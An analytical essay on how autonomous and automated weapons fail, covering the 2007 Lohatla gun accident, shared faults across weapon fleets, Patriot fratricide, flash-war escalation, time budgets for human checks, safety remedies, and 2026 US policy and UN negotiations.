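A faulty weapon can do harm without attacking anything. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys its owner. If an armed drone stops responding to commands, friendly forces have to stay out of its way, as if someone had accidentally mined the area.

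### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla fired on soldiers before its crew could stop it. The defence minister gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

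The guns at Lohatla were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in place, so no software had chosen a target. The incident is therefore evidence about how fast a gun can do harm, not about automatic targeting.

Accounts of the burst disagree. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports him as saying one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. A gun of this type fires about nine rounds a second from each barrel, so one barrel would fire about one round in an eighth of a second and would need about two seconds to fire 15 to 20.

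An early press account was quite different from the official version. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), relaying another newspaper's story, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. Firing the 500 rounds mentioned in the article would have taken nearly half a minute with both barrels at full rate. If the early account is right, someone had time to act but failed to stop the gun, whereas under the official version nobody had time.

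The cause is also in dispute. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports the findings of a military board of inquiry as the minister presented them. The board blamed a mechanical failure between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins.

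Engelbrecht said the board and the police had ruled out negligence and software. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. He said that the end-stops, which keep a gun within a set arc and cut its power if it starts to turn past it, did not seem to have been in place. Before the board reported, Young had told ITWeb that he also suspected the software. His company had worked on upgrades to these guns in the 1990s, and he said he had seen one go out of control several times during firing trials.

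Young's point about end-stops deserves more weight than his suspicion about software. The suspicion rested on trials more than ten years earlier, and the sheared pins are physical evidence for another cause. His point about end-stops is compatible with the board's finding, because a broken pin could have caused the gun to turn and a missing end-stop could have let it keep turning. The January findings were not necessarily final, since the police had passed their file to the public prosecutor, who was likely to order an inquest.

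The fault was latent and fleet-wide, with sheared pins in ten of the 48 guns. According to Lekota, the guns used in the same exercise two days earlier had each fired 500 to 800 rounds without trouble. Yet if the army had picked eight guns at random from the 48, it would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one with a sheared pin.

### Why a fleet differs from a single weapon

Identical weapons can all carry the same fault, much as two channels in one weapon can. Suppose a force has 100 weapons, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day, whether the weapons fail independently or all fail together. The risk of a disaster is completely different:

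| | Independent faults | One fully shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more in a day | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of a month without any failure | Practically zero | 74% |

When faults are independent, something breaks on most days, and the force learns to expect it. A shared fault causes the same average number of failures, but commanders will probably see a perfect first month before all 100 weapons fail on the same day. This makes a shared fault both more dangerous and easier to overlook. Even if only a tenth of each weapon's risk came from a shared fault, the chance of ten or more failures in a day would be about 0.1%, more than 10,000 times the chance with independent faults.

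The calculation for the shared fault also assumes a shared trigger. Every Patriot battery running the same software in 1991 had the same clock flaw, but the size of its timing error depended on how long its computer had been running. Weapons in different places, with different running times and air traffic, will often fail on different days.

Sometimes the trigger is shared too. Scharre, citing a retired Air Force general, describes what happened when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it. The IFF problem on Aegis ships is another shared software fault.

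### Do people fail together too?

Scharre's main argument for keeping people in the loop is that they make different mistakes. One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Identical copies of a program will all make the same mistake at once if they receive the same input.

But crews take the same courses, follow the same doctrine and look at the same displays. Scharre himself quotes an Army investigation that criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community, and he notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. In Skitka's experiments, a second person at the same screen did not reduce errors. If every crew has learned to approve what the computer recommends, 100 crews provide much less protection than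 100 independent judgements would.

Scharre's argument holds in a weaker form. Crews with the same training still differ in experience, what they hear on the radio and how frightened they are, so they share only some of their errors. They can also act on a warning that nobody planned for, such as someone saying that the last target was friendly. The Aegis case fits this, since other crews with the same software did not shoot down a friendly jet, but they may never have faced the same situation. Nobody has measured how much of crews' error is shared, and by the arithmetic above even a small shared part matters a lot.

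Scharre also argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft in 2003. The false track behind the loss of the F/A-18 was rare, but the conditions that led to the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred. This is reasonable, though "many more" depends on how often the fault takes effect. If the batteries mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, as in the earlier illustration, the whole force would make about two errors in a month, and even a slow headquarters could switch the weapons off between errors. Mass fratricide, the destruction of large numbers of friendly forces, requires a fault that makes the weapons misidentify most friendly aircraft, or a trigger that affects many aircraft at once.

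### How one wrong engagement could widen a conflict

In a crisis, a single wrong engagement could do more harm than the physical damage from the strike. Scharre's example is an autonomous drone on patrol during a period of tension. Commanders might prefer it to a crewed aircraft because it risks no pilot and can defend itself if the enemy jams its radio. If it then attacked a real enemy radar before its government had decided to fight, it would have identified the target correctly, but the attack would still be unintended and would in effect have started hostilities.

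The other side would see an attack and have to decide whether somebody had ordered it. An explanation may not help. Scharre points out that during the false Soviet alarm of 1983, Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, but the United States would have denied it whether or not it had launched them. A government whose drone has malfunctioned faces the same difficulty, because an attacker would also say it was an accident.

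However, mistakes do not always lead to war. Iran and the United States did not go to full-scale war after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, and the two governments had days to decide what to do. In a flash war, automated forces on both sides would respond before governments could.

A simple model shows when that danger becomes serious. Suppose each engagement provokes k further engagements on average. If k is below 1, the exchange dies out after a total of

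1 / (1 − k)

engagements. That is 2 if k is 0.5, and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the exchange grows until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out. With k at 1.1, there would be about 64 engagements after 20 rounds of responses. If each round took ten seconds, this would take just over three minutes. If each took two minutes, because missiles have to fly to their targets, it would take 40 minutes, and people might well intervene. No public evidence gives a value of k for real forces. It would depend on how many weapons are within range of one another and on what their rules treat as an attack.

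### The stock-market analogy

The usual example of automated systems setting one another off is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. As Scharre recounts, US regulators found that a program had carried out a very large sale in 20 minutes, when a sale of that size would normally take several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can follow, reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed.

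Others soon disputed that explanation. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent researchers found several contributing factors. Five years of investigation had not settled the dispute, which resembles the problem of telling a malfunction from spoofing.

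The analogy supports a modest claim: programs that each follow their own rules can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can react. It breaks down in several places, and the differences do not all point the same way:

- Stock markets have regulators. After 2010 they introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. As Scharre notes, nobody can call a time-out in a war.
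- Exchanges can cancel trades and prices can recover, but the dead stay dead.
- Trading programs meet in one market and can trade again at once. Weapons have to be within range, their missiles take time to arrive, and they run out of ammunition. All of this slows an exchange down.
- Traders see small crashes often and can learn from them. Armed forces cannot rehearse against an enemy's real software, so they would probably discover a dangerous interaction only when it happened.

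### What a catastrophe would require

People have already died because a weapon failed faster than anyone could correct it, and fleets have had many weapons with the same fault. Flash wars and mass fratricide by autonomous weapons are still conjecture. Defense One describes them as possible "in theory", and Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist.

A malfunction could cause mass fratricide only if several conditions held at once. Real cases have met some of these conditions, but none described here clearly met them all.

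| Condition | F-22s at the date line | Patriots, 2003 | Lohatla, 2007 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weapons share the fault | Yes | Yes, the broad missile criteria | Yes, ten guns with sheared pins | Unknown |
| One trigger affects many of them at once | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| The fault makes them attack wrongly | No, the computers shut down | Yes | Yes, one gun fired in the wrong direction | Unknown |
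| Nobody can stop them in time | Does not apply | Not before the first shot | Yes, in the official account | Yes |

Enough friendly forces or civilians would also have to be within reach, and the weapons would need enough ammunition to hit them. All these conditions are much less likely to occur together than any one is alone, but multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of the combination because the conditions are linked. A large attack brings many identical weapons into use at once, puts many friendly aircraft in the air and gives commanders a reason to take people out of the loop.

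For a flash war to happen, the other side's weapons or officers would have to answer the first mistake with force, and each response would have to provoke at least one more on average, before anyone with the authority to stop it understood what was happening. The first mistake could be a malfunction in a single weapon, so a flash war doesn't depend on a shared fault. It depends mainly on how both sides have set their weapons to respond, and each side knows only its own settings.

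## What can be done when a weapon must act within seconds?

Although neither side in a crisis knows how the other has set its weapons, every crew can work out beforehand how many seconds its own weapon leaves for a human decision. That depends mainly on the threat's speed and how far away the radar detects it.

### A time budget

A missile that skims the sea at a height of five metres stays below the horizon for most of its flight. A ship's radar 15 metres above the water detects it at about 25 kilometres. The missile then takes 83 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

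The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least three kilometres away to stay clear of the debris. Its interceptor averages 750 metres per second, so it needs four seconds to fly that far, and the computer needs five seconds to form a reliable track. The time left for a decision is then

(detection distance − 3 km) / missile speed − 4 s − 5 s

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
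|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 | 28 |
| Left once the missile must be stopped 3 km out | 73 | 24 |
| Left after tracking and interceptor flight | 64 | 15 |
| Left after a 20-second human check | 44 | None (5 short) |

There is plenty of time for a 20-second check with the slower missile, but not enough with the faster one. With these illustrative figures, there is too little time once the missile's speed exceeds about 760 metres per second. A check may fail even when there is time for it, since the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.

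A crew that wants a second shot in case the first misses has even less time. If it takes five seconds to see that an interceptor has missed, the crew has 52 seconds to decide on the first shot at the slower missile. Against the faster one, it would have to fire within a second of detection, before the computer had formed a track. Time also runs short when several missiles arrive at once. If four of the slower ones arrive together, one team checking them in turn can finish only three checks in 64 seconds.

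Earlier detection helps a great deal. If the radar detected the faster missile at 29 kilometres instead of 25, the 20-second check would just about fit. A radar aircraft that detected it at 50 kilometres would leave 43 seconds. The *Gettysburg*'s group had such an aircraft, but its radar was faulty on the night of the accident. Keeping one in the air around the clock is also expensive.

Speed also helps identify a target. A friendly jet can fly at 300 metres per second, so a crew can easily confuse it with a missile at that speed. No fighter flies at 900 metres per second just above the waves, so the missiles that leave no time for a check look least like a returning aircraft. A commander could reasonably let the weapon fire by itself at very fast, low tracks and require approval for slower ones. This rule would not protect against a false track, such as the one behind the loss of the F/A-18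 in 2003, because a false track can have any speed.

### Why switching off is not always safe

A factory can usually stop a faulty machine and lose only production. A ship or base under attack has no such safe option, because switching off its defences exposes the people they protect. A cautious setting also exposes them, though less.

Suppose a battery gives every track a threat score and fires at any track above a threshold. Friendly aircraft score 40 on average and missiles 80, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Over a campaign, 1,000 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles come within range.

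| Battery fires above | Friendly aircraft fired at | Missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 | 2 |
| 65 | 6 | 7 |
| 70 | 1 | 16 |
| Switched off | 0 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 spares about 21 aircraft and lets about 14 more missiles through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missiles would hit and on the ratio of missiles to aircraft. If only 10 missiles came, the same change would still spare 21 aircraft but let through only one or two more missiles. A threshold that suits a heavy raid is therefore too low when most of the traffic is friendly aircraft, which was roughly the Patriots' situation in Iraq.

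Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better identification can reduce the total. If it lowered the average score of friendly aircraft from 40 to 30, a battery with its threshold at 60 would fire at about one of them instead of 23, without missing any more missiles. Some of the remedies below give the crew or the software better information, while others only make the weapon more cautious, which has greater drawbacks in an emergency.

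### Before the emergency

None of the published experiments described here tested these remedies on missile crews. Any claim about how the remedies would have affected past cases is a judgement based on the official inquiries.

Frequent checks of identification equipment shorten the time a fault can stay hidden, but their timing matters. The Tornado's IFF worked on the ground and probably failed later, so more tests before take-off would not have found the fault. A query on the way home, before the aircraft came within range of the Patriots, could have revealed it in time for the aircrew to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

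Intermittent faults like the *Gettysburg*'s call for repeated checks. If a display is wrong a fifth of the time, one check has a 20% chance of finding the fault, and ten checks at unrelated times have an 89% chance. But each query is a radio transmission that an enemy may detect, and some tests take equipment out of service, though the loss is often small. At Dhahran, restarting the Patriot's computer every eight hours would have taken it out of service for at most 90 seconds each time, or 0.3% of the day, and a neighbouring battery might have covered the gap.

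A watch that finds a fault also has to tell the next watch about it. On the *Gettysburg*, the most useful remedy would probably have been a written log that the incoming officer had to read and sign, which would have taken a few minutes per watch. Each entry should explain what the fault means for a decision to fire, for example that, until further notice, a missing friendly reply is not evidence of an enemy.

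In the earlier example of an identifier under attack, an operator who put the chance of a failed identifier at 5% could be 94% sure that an "unknown" was a missile. If such a log entry raised the chance of failure to 50%, the operator could be only 65% sure. The crew might still fire, since a missile would remain more likely than not, but they would have a strong reason to look for other evidence first.

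A log would not have helped with the Tornado, because nobody knew about its fault. It might have saved the F/A-18 if someone had recorded that "ready" now meant "fire" and the tactical director had read the entry at the start of his shift. Technicians also have to close old entries, or the log will get so long that officers sign it without reading.

Crews also need practice with malfunctions. Without telling the crew, an instructor can remove friendly replies from a simulator or add a false track, and measure how long they take to notice. This would have addressed a central weakness in the Patriot crews' training, which Hawley described as mostly rote drills. With one unannounced fault a month, an operator would see twelve in a year, far more than most would ever see at a real console.

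For the *Gettysburg*, the drills would have had to include the carrier's aircraft, which uses fuel and time at sea. If every strange track in training turns out to be a fault, crews may hesitate when a strange track is a missile, so instructors should include some drills in which a track with odd features is an attack. They must also keep simulated data off live displays, where it caused the NORAD false alarm of 1979.

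Limits on area, duration and targets matter most for weapons that nobody can stop after launch, because little other control remains. In the earlier example, cutting the Harpy's search from two and a half hours to half an hour would lower its chance of encountering a friendly radar from 22% to about 5%, but the Harpy would also find fewer enemy radars.

Narrower targeting criteria would very likely have helped the Tornado, since the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were far too broad for Iraq. For the *Gettysburg*, commanders could have set a return lane in which the ship could fire only on positive evidence of an attack. But an enemy might fly down such a lane, and an unfamiliar missile might fall outside narrow criteria. Limits also depend on the judgement of whoever sets them. At Zaporizhzhia, a tighter boundary around the same petrol station would have done little to protect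 the people living beside it.

### During the emergency

Once the attack has started, nobody has time to read a log, so the screen has to show which information is unreliable. It could display "no reply, IFF unreliable" instead of "unknown". The warning should appear only when there is a known problem, because in Skitka's experiments the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference.

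A warning in the Tornado's cockpit would have been useful, but some power failures triggered none there. A label on the tactical director's screen stating that a ready launcher would fire at once might have prevented the launch at the F/A-18. The *Gettysburg*'s software might not have detected its own stale replies, but a sailor who knew about them could have switched on a warning by hand. Automatic warnings catch only the faults that engineers foresaw, and crews soon learn to ignore a screen that reports every trivial defect.

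An independent source of identification is more powerful because it can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose an operator is 94% sure that a track is a missile, and a second source correctly identifies 90% of friendly aircraft and misidentifies 1% of missiles as friendly. The probability that the track is a missile falls to 15% if the second source identifies it as friendly, and rises above 99% if it does not.

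The crew that shot down the Tornado could have used an independent source, but its communications equipment had not arrived. The *Gettysburg* had several sources in principle, but Link 16 had failed that evening and other ships may have shared the IFF fault. Independent sources need separate receivers and separately written software, which is expensive. The crew also needs a few seconds to compare the results, unless software compares them.

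A cap on engagements limits the damage from a fault that nobody has recognised. In the earlier example of ten faulty batteries, requiring renewed approval after two shots would cut the number of friendly aircraft fired at from 60 to 20, provided the crews withheld that approval.

A cap on the number of shots per approval would not have prevented either Patriot shootdown in 2003, because the first shot did the harm each time. On the *Gettysburg*, a cap of one would have made the captain confirm the second shot, and the pause might have given the first warnings time to reach him. But he believed that cruise missiles were approaching, so he might well have confirmed it. In a real raid, the cap becomes dangerous because renewing approval takes time. If eight fast missiles are approaching and the cap is two, the crew has to renew its approval three times. At five seconds each, the renewals use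 all 15 seconds available.

Software can also restrict a weapon's authority to fire when its sensors disagree. If one radar tracks a missile and another detects nothing, the weapon could require an operator's approval before firing at that track. The software can impose this restriction in a fraction of a second, so it suits weapons that act too fast for a person to check each target. If the Patriots in 2003 had needed a second radar to confirm a ballistic missile, the false track might not have led to a launch, unless the interference had affected both radars.

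The isolated battery that shot down the Tornado had no second source against which to check the first. On the *Gettysburg*, software that compared displays across the group might have flagged that some of them showed friendly symbols. The captain was already deciding on each shot, so such a warning would have given him better information without reducing the weapon's authority.

However, an adversary can make the sensors disagree on purpose. If jamming one radar were enough to stop the weapon from firing, an enemy would jam that radar before every attack. Designers should therefore allow the weapon to fire on some tracks even when its sensors disagree, such as those that are low, heading straight for the ship and too fast to be aircraft.

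### The dispute over human control

Several of these remedies assume that a person can still contribute usefully, and specialists disagree about how far that is true. Scharre favours human-machine teams, in which the machine acts quickly and a person can still question and stop it. UNIDIR's 2016 paper argues that such teams are not enough on their own, partly because so much of a complex system is hidden from its operators. Hawley wants crews with much deeper expertise.

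These positions conflict less than they seem to. A team needs an expert, but even an expert cannot diagnose a fault that leaves no sign on the screen. The time available matters more. A skilled crew with a second source of information might well prevent a wrong shot if it has 64 seconds. The team can do little during a 15-second engagement, so the expertise has to go into the settings beforehand.

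Some critics of military AI also doubt that human approval ensures real control over decisions that AI supports. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses raised this doubt at a hearing on AI in the military domain, held in Washington on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or a weapons manufacturer. The hearing was about targeting, where staff may have minutes or hours to decide, so the witnesses' doubts apply even more strongly to a crew with seconds.

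Supporters of faster automation see the shortage of time as a reason to give weapons more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

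The need for speed is a strong argument for automating a ship's defences, because a fast missile leaves no time for a human check. It is a much weaker argument for automating attacks on fixed targets. The school at Minab would still have been there an hour later, so there would have been time to check what it was. The need to react quickly is also a reason to automate a reliable weapon, but it isn't evidence that the weapon's software works.

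Others want to ban some autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition would ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans.

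Most defences against missiles would escape a ban on targeting people, because they fire at objects. It is less clear whether they would pass the tests of control and predictability. A weapon that must act within 15 seconds fails if meaningful control requires a person to decide on each target, but it could pass if setting narrow limits beforehand is enough. Latent failures make predictability hard to apply as a legal test, because a weapon with a hidden fault looks predictable until something triggers the fault. The Patriot at Dhahran would have seemed predictable to anyone who tested it soon after start-up.

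### What the American directive requires

The United States has the most detailed public rules on these questions. The current debate concerns the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, whose definitions of autonomy and failure appeared earlier. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the 2023 edition was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the policy in March.

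The Department of Defense requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials of autonomous weapons, regardless of how the military buys them. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, which would help when the surroundings no longer match the training images.

The directive requires new tests when a weapon already in service is changed, to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's chief of operational testing can also order tests of every new operating state, and commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and its operators' training. The directive did not exist in 2003. If it had, and had been applied strictly, somebody would have had a reason to test the combination of automatic mode and standby launchers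 before crews relied on it. A single test could have shown that switching the launchers to "ready" would cause the system to fire.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Leaving the rate open is sensible because a ship's gun and a loitering drone involve different trade-offs, but it also means an outsider cannot tell from the directive whether one wrong shot in 1,000 engagements would be acceptable.

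A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The operator needs clear feedback on the system's state and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements include two of the remedies above, limits and a visible status.

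Ending the engagement is usually the safe choice for a slow drone searching a wide area, but when the weapon is a ship's last defence, it may let the incoming missile through. Asking the operator may take longer than the missile's remaining flight. The rule also depends on the weapon detecting that it has gone outside its limits. The *Gettysburg*'s missiles would probably have counted as within their limits, since they flew at the targets the captain had chosen, within the intended area.

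### Do the fastest weapons still escape senior review?

The 2023 text of the directive still exempts supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior approval. The weapon need not be at the place it protects, so a networked battery some distance away can qualify. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, legal review and the full testing described above, but they do not need a second review by officials outside the programme. Before a non-exempt weapon is fielded, those officials must verify, among other things, that somebody is monitoring changes in its "operational environment, data inputs, and use". The monitoring rule for all weapons covers changes in design and environment but not in use, and a change in use made "ready" dangerous in 2003.

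There are good reasons to exempt these weapons: they protect people from attacks that leave little time, armed forces have decades of experience with them, and they do not target people directly. A slow review could also leave a base undefended. But the exemption depends on an operator being able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which the time budget makes doubtful for the fastest threats. A weapon may meet the definition because it has a stop button, even though its operator is in practice out of the loop. A weapon that fires only at objects can also still kill people, such as the crew of a friendly aircraft.

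The exemption would be better if it depended on evidence that trained operators can stop a faulty engagement in the time available. A programme could inject faults in realistic trials and record how often operators stop the weapon in time. If they usually can't, the weapon would go to senior review or need stricter limits. The trials would cost money and might delay a defence that crews need urgently, but the directive already lets the deputy secretary of defense waive senior review in cases of urgent military need.

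### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article also cites an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in operations, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's six 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

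Monitoring after deployment is the safeguard most relevant to latent failures, because it can reveal conditions that testers did not foresee. However, GAO looked at only 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of those 10 were at an early stage. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The finding on staffing is firmer. The division that helps teach these guidelines was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

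The directive is also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the White House's 90-day order came in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that also requires yearly reviews. Just Security reported in late July that the update was still pending, and no new edition had appeared by early October, a month after the 3 September deadline. It is worth checking whether a later text has replaced the 2023 requirements before relying on them.

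CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This would bring targeting databases like the one behind the Minab strike under the rules for weapons. It would also make testing much harder, because many feeds and programs that change at different times would count as one system.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. He warned that an update that weakened safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The letter predates any new text, so it records his concerns rather than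 any change the Pentagon has made.

His concern about testing follows from the earlier rule for clean test records. If the schedule leaves time for only 3,000 trials instead of 30,000, a clean record can show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, instead of one in 10,000. Annual reviews could still improve safety if they carried lessons from accidents like the *Gettysburg*'s into the rules within a year. Their effect depends on whether the Pentagon uses them to add or remove tests.

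The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous weapons faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement that emphasises speed, scale and cost, and does not mention safety or testing.

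A single headquarters could still make fleets safer if it collected fault reports from every service and sent warnings to all users, which the Army failed to do properly before Dhahran. But buying large numbers of identical drones would increase the risk of common-cause failures. Much of the headquarters' authority is unsettled because a new command needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

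### The outcome in Geneva

International rules are further off. The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its 128 parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

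About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. Russia's objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

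The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Both reactions are reasonable, because more than ten years of talks have produced a mandate to draft a text, but it may end up as voluntary guidance.

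Even a binding treaty might do little about several of the failures described here. The expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, and the public debate centres on human control and the protection of civilians. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a treaty could make that duty more specific for drones like those at Zaporizhzhia. But humanitarian law does not generally protect soldiers from their own side's mistakes. Preventing friendly fire like that in the Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases would still depend largely on national testing rules, allied procedures and the people who set up the weapon before the attack.
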